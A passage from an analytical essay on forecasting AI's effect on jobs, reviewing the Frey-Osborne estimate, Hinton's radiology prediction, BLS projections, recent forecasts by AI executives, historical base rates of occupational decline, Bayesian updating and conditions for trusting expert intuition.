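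Frey and Osborne then used a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases. They described each occupation with nine measures from a US government database, such as how much originality, persuasion and finger dexterity it required. They chose these because they thought computers were still bad at creative work, social interaction and handling awkward objects. They trained the classifier to relate these measures to the experts' labels, then used it to estimate the probability that each of the study's 702 occupations could be automated.

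Finally, they added up the workers in every occupation with a probability of at least 70%, which they called "high risk", to get the 47%. The cut-off is arbitrary and affects the result a lot. Coelli and Borland found that 64% of workers would have been at high risk with a cut-off of 50%, and 31% with a cut-off of 90%.

The experts' opinions are the only information about automation in this calculation, and some of them are questionable. The experts labelled accountants as automatable, but Coelli and Borland doubt that computers could have done all of an accountant's work, which includes interviewing staff and advising managers. The classifier also sometimes contradicted the experts. The American Action Forum, a US think tank, notes that the experts had labelled waiters as safe, but the classifier gave waiters a 94% chance of being automatable. Osborne and Frey defend that result by pointing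 to Eatsa, a restaurant chain that opened without waiters. Eatsa shows that a restaurant can operate without waiters, but one chain is weak evidence that most restaurants will.

Other researchers started from the same labels and reached much lower totals than Osborne and Frey's 47%. A team at the University of Mannheim estimated that 9% of US jobs were at risk, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, estimated 14% across its members. Osborne and Frey criticise the Mannheim team for using workers' sex, education and income to estimate whether a machine could do their jobs. Their objection is reasonable, but the range from 9% to 47% still shows how much these estimates depend on choices made after the experts had given their opinions.

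Newspapers often presented the 47% as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. Even Handel's study calls it a forecast of a 47% decline in jobs over 20 years. Osborne and Frey replied in 2018 that their study "wasn't even a prediction" and gave no timeline. The figure was an estimate of exposure, meaning how much of the work a technology could do. They had written that they had not tried to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated.

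The misreading was partly their fault, however. Coelli and Borland quote passages from the published paper in which the period is "perhaps a decade or two" and computers would probably replace the high-probability occupations "relatively soon". A reader could reasonably take that as a forecast with a deadline between 2023 and 2033.

Coelli and Borland tested whether the estimates helped to predict changes in US employment from 2013 to 2018, by checking whether high-risk occupations did worse than others. Employment in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4%, compared with 10.9% in the rest, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance. The number of personal care aides, one of the high-risk occupations, nearly doubled from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

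The full probabilities were more informative than the high-risk label. An occupation with a probability of 100% grew about 6.6 percentage points less than one with a probability of 0%, a statistically significant difference. But economists already had a simpler way to predict which occupations would struggle, based on whether the work was routine and whether it was mental or manual. Simon's distinction from 1960 predicted employment better than Frey and Osborne's classifier did. Once Coelli and Borland accounted for the type of work, the difference associated with the classifier's probabilities shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. Routine mental work, such as data entry, grew by only about 1%, while the other groups grew by 11 or 12%.

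In this test, the estimates were a poor guide to employment in the short run. But the test covers only five years and ended before chatbots could draft a contract or write a working program, so it doesn't establish how many of the 702 occupations machines will be able to do by 2033.

### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. The New Republic quotes him as saying "it might be 10 years", a qualification that many accounts leave out. Gans, an economist who was in the audience, recalls that the other AI researchers on stage didn't object. The argument seemed compelling because deep learning had recently become very good at recognising images, and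 radiologists spend much of their time looking at images.

Hinton predicted that AI would take over the diagnosis of images, and he advised people to stop training radiologists. Gans separates the prediction from the advice. Hinton had the expertise to make the prediction, but the advice also depended on hospitals, insurers, regulators and patients, about which he had no special knowledge.

The prediction about capability was wrong after five years but looks much more accurate after ten. Even in 2025, most radiology programs could detect only one condition in one type of image. That September, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested general-purpose AI models on 50 difficult cases. Qualified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%.

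A specialised system did far better a year later. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 reported in *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026) that Alibaba and several hospitals had built a model that looks for 146 conditions in 18 abdominal organs. The researchers compared it with 26 radiologists on CT scans from 300 patients. Its average performance beat 23 of them, and the three who did slightly better were all senior.

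They also tested the model on almost 40,000 real examinations, where it had an average AUC of 0.913. This means the model would score a patient with a condition above a patient without it about 91% of the time, but AUC doesn't measure whether the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

These results cover one type of scan of one part of the body, and doctors normally also know a patient's symptoms and medical history. But Knowable Magazine reports that AI now matches or exceeds physicians' performance in radiology. Hinton's ten-year forecast therefore came roughly true for some important kinds of image, though he was far too confident in calling the five-year version "completely obvious".

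Hinton's advice about training was bad. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in the decade after his prediction. Their average salary rose to $571,000 in 2025, and 1,470 of the 7,469 jobs advertised in May 2026 had been open for more than 60 days. Training takes five or six years, so a doctor who ignored Hinton and started in 2017 would have finished around 2022 or 2023, during a severe shortage of radiologists. The New Republic's writer, a doctor in training, knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

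Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about analysing images. That fits the sentence about deep learning, but it doesn't fit the advice, since it would make little sense to stop training radiologists if hospitals were going to need more of them. (Diagnosis takes up only about a third of their time, and the US public insurers, Medicare and Medicaid, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.)

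Gans and his co-authors made a better forecast about radiology in their book *Prediction Machines*. They listed five tasks in medical imaging that people would continue to do in the short and medium term, including interpreting the machine's output and sometimes overruling it. They were right, although they left open whether radiologists or other specialists would do this work.

Gans considers the survival of radiology jobs good evidence that other jobs are safe too, because radiology seemed so clearly at risk. It is some evidence, but unlike radiology, many office jobs have no law or insurance rule that requires a human to do them.

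### Truck and taxi drivers

Successful demonstrations of self-driving vehicles began in 2005, and forecasts that they would replace drivers became common afterwards. Frey and Osborne's experts labelled taxi, bus and delivery drivers as fully automatable. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road in 2020, but it had none by the end of that year.

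Driverless services have arrived since then, but on a much smaller scale. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, sells driverless rides in several US cities, and Aurora began hauling freight in driverless trucks in Texas in 2025. The people who said in 2013 that machines would be able to drive taxis were right, at least in the areas where these companies operate, but anyone who expected most drivers to lose their jobs within a few years was wrong.

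The number of heavy truck drivers in the United States rose 8.9% between 2008 and 2018, from about 1.80 million to 1.96 million. There were no commercial driverless trucks during those years, so the growth shows only that the technology took longer than expected. People sometimes cite these figures to show that truck drivers are safe from automation, but the figures can't be used to predict what will happen to drivers if driverless trucks become cheap and common.

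Forecasters have also exaggerated how many jobs are at risk. Handel notes that some estimates count three million drivers as vulnerable to self-driving trucks, but that figure includes delivery and sales drivers. Only about 1.7 million drove heavy trucks, and some of those drove vehicles such as cement mixers, which don't make the long motorway journeys that best suit driverless trucks.

### The official projections

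The cases above are a biased sample, because they are famous partly for how bold the forecasts were. The Bureau of Labor Statistics provides a fairer sample, since it publishes ten-year projections for hundreds of occupations, however unremarkable the projections are.

Handel collected 27 occupations that well-known books and articles had cited as threatened by robots and AI, and compared the Bureau's projections for 2008 to 2018 with what happened. Total employment in the occupations he could track grew by 7.5%, compared with 6.6% for all jobs, and close to the 7.8% the Bureau had projected. The results for individual occupations were much less reassuring, as these eight examples show.

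| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2% | +49.4% |
| Customer service representatives | +17.7% | +32.0% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | +26.3% | +13.7% |
| Heavy truck drivers | +12.9% | +8.9% |
| Reporters and news analysts | −6.3% | −28.3% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | +8.1% | −20.5% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
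| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |

The total was accurate largely by luck, because large errors cancelled out. Handel divided the occupations into those threatened mainly by newer AI and robots and those that older computer technology had probably already affected. The Bureau projected growth of 8.7% for the AI and robot group, which grew by 13.9%. It projected 7.1% for the other group, which grew by 2.7%.

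The people who warned about telemarketers were right, and the Bureau's projection would have badly misled a telemarketer who relied on it. The projection for ticket agents was worse because it was in the wrong direction. But someone who told interpreters in 2008 that machine translation would soon ruin them would have been wrong for at least a decade.

Not all of these changes were due to technology. The Bureau counts software developers separately from computer programmers and revised its list of occupations during the period, so some of the programmers may only have changed titles. The number of surgeons in the same data fell by 30%, which few people would attribute to automation. Handel's comparison is also an imperfect test because many of the warnings appeared partway through the decade.

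The Bureau of Labor Statistics had a similar record in the following years. Its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014 to 2024 reports that the Bureau correctly projected whether an occupational group would grow or decline 86% of the time. But most occupations grow when the economy does. Eighteen of the 22 major groups grew over the decade, so a person who predicted growth for all of them would have been right 82% of the time.

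The Bureau's projections were slightly more accurate than a simple rule that every occupation would keep the same share of total employment. The Bureau was closer for 475 detailed occupations and the rule was closer for 345, and the Bureau's total error was about 7% smaller. It projected overall employment growth of 6.5%, about half the actual figure of 12.9%.

*How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (Heppner, 2025) finds that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics often gets the direction right but has historically underestimated changes in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. New technology causes some of the largest errors. For example, the Bureau projected that the number of data scientists would grow by 23%, but it grew by 553%. *The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal, 1999), a review by a Bureau official, concluded that the Bureau had projected broad trends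 fairly accurately but that its accuracy had not increased over time.

This record matters because people now use the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections to reassure workers about AI. For instance, CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites a projection of 5% growth in radiology employment between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. The Bureau itself is more careful, saying that it adjusts its projections for new technology conservatively, only when there is convincing evidence, and that uncertainty about AI's effects remains very high.

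The Bureau also assumes full employment in 2034, the final year of its projections. The projections can suggest how workers might be spread across occupations that year, but because of this assumption they can't count as evidence against a forecast of mass unemployment.

### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

One prominent recent forecast came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He told the news site Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*).

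This claim is more specific than most, but it uses "could" instead of giving a probability, and there is no standard statistic for entry-level white-collar jobs. Unemployment is easier to check, although a severe recession could also push it to 10%, as one did in 2009.

Amodei's forecasts have since varied. In a January 2026 essay he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned that it could create a lasting underclass of unemployed or very low-paid people. In May he was more optimistic, suggesting that if AI did 90% of a job, the remaining 10% would expand to fill people's time and make them about ten times as productive. In June he warned again that large, lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

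Forecasters are sensible to change their minds when they learn something, but these statements predict quite different outcomes, and Amodei attached no probability to any of them. He can claim to have been right whether or not employment collapses, by citing what he said in January and June if it does and what he said in May if it doesn't.

In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI made a forecast about tasks rather than jobs, with a much shorter deadline. He said that AI would automate most of the tasks of office workers such as lawyers and accountants within 12 to 18 months.

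Some forecasts are reassuring. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI". His forecast has a deadline, but no probability or threshold either.

The table gives the deadlines for these forecasts. It also includes Amodei's earlier forecast about code.

| Forecast | Made in | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
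|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone, unemployment at 10 to 20% | May 2025 | May 2026 to May 2030 | Open |
| Suleyman: AI automates most office tasks | February 2026 | February to August 2027 | Open |
| McCrory: no noticeable rise in unemployment because of AI | July 2026 | July 2027 | Open |

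The early end of Amodei's range has passed, and unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, so the fastest version of his forecast was wrong. The slowest version has more than three years left, so critics who call the whole forecast false and supporters who treat every layoff as proof of it are both judging too early.

Forecasters can also concede too early. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in May 2026 that he was "delighted to be wrong" about AI's effect on jobs, but a small effect by mid-2026 doesn't show that the effect will still be small in 2030.

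### What the employment data show so far

US employment data from 2026 show little sign of mass job losses. In the July essay containing his forecast, McCrory drew on 18 months of Anthropic's economic research and found no significant effect of AI on the US labour market as a whole. There were roughly as many job openings as unemployed people, and the share of people in their prime working years with jobs was near its highest level in decades.

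McCrory also compared unemployment across occupations by how many of their tasks people automate with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, unemployment should have risen faster in occupations where more tasks are automated, but it hadn't. This is stronger evidence than the national unemployment rate, because a strong economy could hide job losses in a few occupations but would not so easily hide a difference between those occupations and others.

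But the comparison leaves out graduates who have never had a job, because US surveys assign unemployed people to an occupation based on their last job. If law firms stopped hiring new paralegals but kept the ones they had, unemployment among paralegals might not rise.

There is some evidence that this is happening. McCrory himself notes that hiring of young workers has slowed in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks. In 2025, Stanford researchers led by Erik Brynjolfsson used payroll records to show that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly.

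Something other than AI could have caused the losses. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back after interest rates rose in 2022, at about the time chatbots became popular. Companies that need to save money often stop recruiting before they dismiss experienced staff, so young programmers would have had trouble finding work even without AI. To test this explanation, the Stanford researchers excluded technology firms, and their result held. That makes AI a more plausible cause, but they still had to infer its role from the timing and pattern of the losses.

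Employers' announcements are also inconclusive. Snap and Block both cited AI when they laid off thousands of people, but a company's stated reason for a layoff may not be the real one.

The Stanford result and McCrory's could both be correct, because young workers in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. If they made up 2% of it (an invented figure) and 13% of them became unemployed, the national unemployment rate would rise by only about a quarter of a percentage point, which would be easy to miss among its normal ups and downs. Unemployment would have to rise by nearly six points from its June 2026 level to reach even the bottom of the range Amodei described, so job losses would have to spread well beyond people in their early twenties.

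## How should a base rate be chosen when the technology may be new in kind?

Amodei has forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Nobody can check this yet, but a forecaster can look up how often jobs have disappeared that quickly. Occupations have rarely vanished, and few have lost half their workers within a decade. It is harder to decide whether this history is a good guide to AI, which some people expect to do almost any kind of work.

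### Reference class forecasting

In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman joined a team that was writing a course on decision-making for Israeli schools. The members' private estimates of the time remaining ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's expert on curricula how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years. He hadn't used this knowledge in his own estimate, and the team ended up needing eight years.

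Kahneman and Tversky's outside view is meant to prevent this mistake. A forecaster could apply it to paralegals in four steps:

1. Choose a reference class, such as office occupations since 1950.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that class, including how many occupations grew, shrank slightly or halved.
3. Estimate where paralegals will fall in that distribution, using whatever is special about their case.
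4. Move the estimate back towards the class average.

A simple formula for the last step is:

corrected forecast = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past estimates and outcomes, so it is 0 if the estimates were useless and 1 if they tracked the outcomes perfectly. Suppose employment in the class fell by an average of 5% per decade, and a forecaster who has studied legal AI expects a fall of 50% for paralegals. If r is 0.3, the corrected forecast is a fall of 18.5%. (These figures are invented.)

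Lovallo and Kahneman recommended the same approach to executives in their 2003 Harvard Business Review article *Delusions of Success*. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large building projects, then helped make it part of government planning. He had found that rail projects cost about 45% more than planned on average. In 2004 he helped write guidance for the UK Department for Transport that planners should add 40% to a rail project's estimated cost for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance. Planners could get the second figure only from the whole distribution of past overruns, because an average doesn't show how bad the worst cases were.

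Flyvbjerg could compare dozens of railways with recorded budgets and final costs, but people who forecast job losses have to decide which occupations are comparable and what counts as replacement. These choices can change the base rate greatly.

### Occupations that vanished

One of the lowest base rates comes from *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016), which tracks the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census through 2010. Many had disappeared by then, but only elevator operators had done so mainly because of automation. Others, such as boarding-house keepers, disappeared because demand for their services fell. Bessen treats telegraph operators separately because their technology became obsolete.

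According to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*, which cites a report by Quartz, 32 occupations were lost to falling demand and five to obsolescence. Bessen's distinction between automation and obsolescence is useful for studying automation, but telegraph operators lost their jobs all the same. If obsolescence counts as replacement by technology, the total rises from one occupation to six.

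Even elevator operators took decades to disappear. ITIF's *False Alarmism* (2017) dates the self-service elevator to the 1920s, though other accounts date an automatic elevator to as early as 1900. The number of operators kept growing until at least 1950, when there were 114,473, then fell to almost zero by 1990. A 1925 prediction that machines would replace elevator operators would have been right, but a young operator who ignored it could have worked another 25 years in a growing occupation.

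These counts understate how often narrowly defined jobs disappear. Automatic machines replaced the boys who set up bowling pins, and record factories probably no longer employ sieve gyrators, who sifted crushed shellac. Neither job appears in Bessen's total. A census category usually covers many kinds of work, so it can survive while some of the jobs inside it disappear.

Changes in classification can also make an occupation seem to disappear. In ITIF's data, the number of decorators and window dressers grew for at least 70 years and then dropped to zero in 1970, which ITIF attributed to a change in the categories.

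### Occupations that shrank

Most people who worry about their jobs would care about a large decline in their occupation even if it survived. Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, matched Swedish workers' occupations in 1985 to changes in US employment between 1984 and 2016. Few occupations vanished, but 13% of the workers were in occupations that later shrank by more than 25%, and 8% were in occupations where technology had probably contributed to a decline of that size.

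The table compares these results with the counts from the 1950 census. The last column converts each figure to a rate per decade, assuming the risk was constant over the period.

| Reference class | What counts as replacement | Share over the whole period | Approximate share per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census occupations, 1950–2010 | Gone, mainly through automation | 0.4% | 0.06% |
| The same | Gone, through automation or obsolescence | 2.2% | 0.4% |
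| The same | Gone, through automation, obsolescence or falling demand | 14% | 2.5% |
| Swedish workers, by occupation in 1985 | Shrank by more than 25%, with a link to technology | 8% | 2.6% |
| The same | Shrank by more than 25%, for any reason | 13% | 4.3% |

The highest rate is about 70 times the lowest, so someone could accurately quote the top row to reassure workers or the bottom row to alarm them. The rows also count different things, since the census figures are shares of occupations and the Swedish ones are shares of workers.

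The last row helps to estimate how often occupations halve within a decade, which no row gives directly. An occupation that halves in ten years will usually end a 32-year period more than 25% below where it started, so halvings should generally be less common than declines of that size. This suggests a base rate somewhat below 4% per decade. The 4% is only a rough ceiling, because it misses occupations that grew a lot before they collapsed.

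Edin and colleagues also found that workers in declining occupations earned only 2 to 5% less over the following 28 years than similar workers elsewhere. Those who had been in the lowest-paid third of their occupation lost 8 to 11%. Many people retired or changed occupation, and Sweden spends heavily on retraining, which may have helped.

### Which decades belong in the class?

Some periods have been much more disruptive than others. ITIF added up the gains and losses of all US occupations relative to total employment, a measure it calls churn. Churn was above 50% in the decades between 1850 and 1870, when millions of people started farming, but only 14% in the 2000s and 6% in the first half of the 2010s. ITIF concluded that everyone should calm down about technology and jobs.

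In *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) used a similar measure and agreed that 1990 to 2017 was the calmest period since 1880. In their data the most disruptive period was 1940 to 1970, when farm jobs were still disappearing and workers were leaving the railways. But they found signs of faster change since 2017. Office and administrative jobs fell by 22% as a share of employment between 2012 and 2022, after a 12% fall in the previous decade.

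A calm period before a technology spreads is weak evidence about what will happen after it does. ITIF, which campaigns for faster innovation, wrote in 2017 that a new wave of technology was coming, "but likely not for a while". OpenAI released ChatGPT five years later. The historical figures remain useful, but ITIF had little basis for assuming the calm would continue.

Farming is the largest case of decline in these data. Farmers and farm labourers made up more than 40% of US workers in 1880 and about 3% in 1970, and their share fell by at least 20% in a typical decade. At 20% per decade, a share takes about 31 years to halve. Technology therefore removed almost all of the country's largest occupation without halving it in a typical decade, and a forecaster who looked only for sudden collapses would have missed the decline.

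The result also depends on whether a forecaster counts jobs or shares. Retail sales jobs fell from 7.5% of US employment in 2013 to 5.7% in 2023, so their share shrank by about 25%. The number of these jobs fell by a smaller proportion, roughly a tenth (850,000 jobs), because total employment grew. The fall in the number of jobs is more relevant to a shop worker who fears being laid off.

### Telephone operators and film processing

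National figures can hide sudden losses in particular places. *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, a study of telephone operators, found that 332 of roughly 3,000 US cities had made their first switch to dial telephones, which let callers connect themselves, by 1940. In cities with fewer than 100,000 people, telephone companies typically converted all subscribers at once. An operator could therefore lose her job overnight while about nine in ten cities still had no dial service. The occupation was still shrinking decades later, and fell by 57% between 2000 and 2015 in ITIF's data.

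Film processing declined much faster once the decline began. Engineers at Kodak, the dominant American film company, built a digital camera in 1975, but employment in photo labs held up for decades. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* reported 52,290 photographic processing machine operators, and *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2008* reported 49,550, a fall of only 5% in about six years, during which digital cameras became common.

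The Bureau later combined these operators with other photographic process workers. In the combined category, *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* counted 50,570 workers and *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2021* counted 5,740, a fall of 89%. Department stores and other general merchandise stores employed about 20,900 of them in 2011 and 310 in 2021. Kodak filed for bankruptcy in January 2012.

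A forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* says that the occupation halved between 2010 and 2015. Official counts make this plausible, since a steady decline from 2011 to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure of 8,880 for 2020 would have left about 23,000 workers in 2015. The forecaster argues from this that job losses can be surprisingly slow, because losing half the jobs took five years even after the technology behind them was obsolete. But that is very fast compared with the decline of farm or elevator jobs, and five years is also the longest deadline in Amodei's forecast.

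Past employment would have been a poor warning. A forecaster in 2008 who extended the trend of the previous six years would have expected a decline of less than 1% per year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had identified the right technology, but its outlook wasn't much better because it greatly underestimated the effect. In *Photographic Process Workers and Processing Machine Operators*, a page archived in 2004, it expected "little or no employment growth" as digital photography became commonplace.

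Whether this case belongs in a reference class of industries that technology destroyed also depends on what "industry" means. Film processing almost disappeared, but people now take far more pictures than they did in 2002. If the industry is the companies that process film, it collapsed, but if it includes everyone who earns money from taking and sharing pictures, it survived and different people and companies now earn the money. Forecasts that AI will replace the legal or software industry have the same ambiguity.

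### Combining a base rate with new evidence

A base rate is only a starting point. If an AI system passes a difficult test of paralegal work, the forecaster should raise the probability that the occupation will halve, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. Its simplest form uses odds, which are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

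The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the event were coming than if it were not.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 3% of occupations halve within a decade, and that AI passes such a test beforehand in 50% of the occupations that go on to halve and in 10% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is 50 divided by 10, or 5. The old odds are 3 to 97, so the new odds are 15 to 97, a probability of about 13%.

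It may be easier to picture 1,000 occupations, of which 30 will halve. AI passes the test in 15 of those 30, and in 97 of the 970 that won't halve. So only 15 of the 112 occupations where AI passes will halve. A pass is evidence that an occupation will halve, but most occupations where AI passes won't, because the group that won't halve is so much larger.

The next table shows how much the answer depends on both numbers.

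| Base rate | Evidence twice as likely if the halving is coming | Five times as likely | Twenty times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 17% |
| 3% | 6% | 13% | 38% |
| 10% | 18% | 36% | 69% |

Two people who agree about the test result can reasonably reach forecasts of 5% and 36% because they chose different reference classes. If they argue only about how impressive the AI system is, they may never find out why they disagree.

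The likelihood ratio is usually a guess, because nobody has records of how often AI passed tests before occupations shrank by half. Forecasters can also exaggerate it by counting the same evidence twice. Two independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 5, would raise a probability of 3% to 44%. But if the same AI model passes a test for paralegals and a similar one for legal secretaries, the second result adds much less, because a model that passes the first will probably pass the second.

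The rule also shows how much evidence a bold claim needs. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, the AI researcher Ethan Mollick bet in 2016 that robots would take half of all warehouse jobs within ten years. Warehouse employment instead doubled, to about 1.8 million. Someone who started from a base rate of 3% would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 32 to consider that loss of jobs as likely as not. The existence of robots that could move some boxes was probably not evidence that strong, though one lost bet doesn't show that Mollick was unreasonable.

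### The objection that AI has no reference class

All of these base rates come from technologies that did a limited range of tasks. Self-service elevators replaced operators but couldn't do the clerical jobs that some operators might have taken next. Tractors replaced farm labourers but couldn't work in factories. If AI becomes able to do nearly all work as well and as cheaply as people, it could also do the new jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into. None of the 271 census occupations faced a technology like that, so their survival would be weak evidence that jobs would survive such an AI.

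This objection is serious, and even Bessen accepted part of it. He wrote that future AI might be able to automate jobs completely, although in 2016 he thought this was unlikely in more than a few occupations in the near future. People who rely on history have also forecast AI's abilities badly, as the superforecasters did in 2022.

One answer is to use a broader reference class. Economists describe steam power and electricity as general-purpose technologies, which are widely used, keep improving and make other inventions possible. Deming and colleagues think AI may belong in this group and expect any disruption to take decades, as it did with earlier technologies of this kind. Edison invented his light bulb in 1879, but only 3% of US homes had electric lighting in 1899, and only half of factory capacity ran on electricity in the early 1920s. Steam-powered factories had to be arranged around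 heavy driveshafts, so owners gained the full benefit of electricity only when they redesigned their buildings.

This comparison is helpful because the same cause of delay could apply to AI. A law firm may have to reorganise how it trains staff, checks documents and charges clients before it can manage with half as many paralegals. But AI reaches offices through computers and internet connections that already exist, so it may spread faster than electricity did. The Metaculus forecaster who cited film processing expects AI to change the economy faster than almost any earlier technology, but thinks new companies built around AI will need several years to displace existing ones.

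The class is also very small. Deming and colleagues name four examples, including Toyota's method of running factories. Four cases can suggest what to look for, but they are too few to provide a distribution of outcomes like the one Flyvbjerg had for railways.

In the 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief made a more alarming comparison, suggesting that human workers might become unnecessary, as farm horses did when tractors replaced them. The horse and electricity comparisons lead to opposite forecasts, and neither includes enough cases to provide a base rate.

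Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, criticized this kind of argument in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). He pointed out that people had begun to use "outside view" for loose analogies, deference to experts and a general suspicion of strange conclusions, among other things. The evidence that reference classes improve forecasts doesn't automatically apply to these other methods, but the shared name can make it seem to. Kokotajlo recommended dropping the term and naming the specific method instead.

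His complaint is fair and applies to both sides. "AI is just another tool, so jobs will be fine" and "workers are the new horses" are both analogies. A forecaster who says that one of 271 occupations disappeared through automation in 60 years has at least named a reference class that others can check and criticise.

A forecaster can also use several reference classes and report the range. They might start with 0.4% for occupations that disappeared because of technology, 3% for a halving within a decade, and something higher for occupations whose main product has a digital substitute, as photographic film did. The choice of class doesn't matter if every starting point leads to the same conclusion, but if the conclusion changes from "unlikely" to "probable", the forecaster should say so instead of picking one class.

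### Probabilities for something that has never happened

If AI that can do nearly all paid work has no precedent, its base rate is zero. But a probability of zero would be unreasonable, because under Bayes' rule no amount of evidence could raise it. In the 18th century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that avoids this problem by giving an event that has not happened in n trials a probability of 1/(n + 2) on the next one.

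Researchers founded the field of AI at a workshop in 1956. If each year since then counts as a trial, there were 70 failures by 2026. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of success of 1 in 72 for the next year and about 12% for the next ten years.

The rule assumes an even chance of success before any failures have been observed, so in 1956 it would have implied a 50% chance of success within a year. Nobody should have believed that, and the error still affects the rule's estimate 70 years later.

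Tom Davidson corrected this in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He replaced the 2 in Laplace's formula with N, so the probability becomes 1/(n + N), or 1/N in the first year. To choose N, he looked at how often researchers had achieved other ambitious goals, including technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, inventions that transformed work, and proofs of famous mathematical conjectures. His central choice was about 300. The table applies different values of N to the ten years after 2026.

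| Chance assumed for the first year of research | Chance of success in the next ten years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |

Davidson also tried measuring trials by growth in research effort and computing power instead of by years. This raises the probability, because both have grown very quickly. Combining several versions, he estimated about an 8% chance, with a range from 1% to 18%, that by 2036 AI could do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person.

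With this method, a forecaster can give a reasonable starting probability to an unprecedented event. But Davidson deliberately ignored what AI systems could already do, so the 8% was not meant as a final forecast. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 would raise it to 30%. AI has improved greatly since 2021, and a forecaster who still quoted 8% in 2026 without considering that progress would be misusing the method.

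### When to rely on history

Historical base rates deserve a lot of weight in a forecast about one occupation over the next few years. They already reflect many of the obstacles that slow a technology down, such as contracts, regulation, habits and the cost of reorganising a business. Better AI doesn't remove all of these obstacles. People who expect an occupation to halve by 2030 should explain why it will resemble film processing more than farming or elevators.

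History is a much weaker guide to what would happen if AI could do nearly everything. Someone who responds to that possibility by citing calm labour markets in the 2000s is assuming that such AI won't arrive, which is the point in dispute.

A forecaster can combine both views by weighting each view's estimate by the chance that it applies. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such AI arrives early enough in the next decade to affect paralegals. If it does, suppose the occupation has a 50% chance of halving by the end of the decade, and otherwise the historical 3%. The overall chance of halving is then 0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 3%, or about 8%. If the chance of such AI is 50% instead, the overall chance rises to about 27%. These numbers are invented too, but they show that most of the disagreement may be about AI's future abilities rather than the history of jobs.

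Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who look at the same data still disagree widely about those abilities. They recommend choosing in advance some events that would justify a change of mind, such as AI systems completing weeks-long software projects on their own, or the automation of more than half of AI research. Either event should lead a forecaster to raise the first probability in the calculation, and so to rely less on what happened to elevator operators.

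## When does an expert's gut feeling deserve weight?

Past cases can't tell us the chance that AI will soon do nearly all paid work, so forecasters often rely on the judgement of people who build or study AI. An expert's intuition deserves most weight when it concerns something fairly regular that the expert has predicted many times, quickly learning the results. Predictions about the next AI models partly meet this standard, but predictions about employment across an economy mostly don't, even when the same person makes both.

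### Two conditions for trusting intuition

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started from opposite views of experts. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of one plan, ran through it in their minds and acted on it without comparing alternatives. The commanders were often right. Kahneman had once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

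The two men spent several years on a joint paper, expecting to disagree, and found that they agreed on most points. In Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), intuition is a form of recognition. A commander notices something about a burning building, and memory supplies the rest. This works only if two conditions hold:

- The environment contains reliable cues to what will happen next.
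- The person has had enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is quick and clear.

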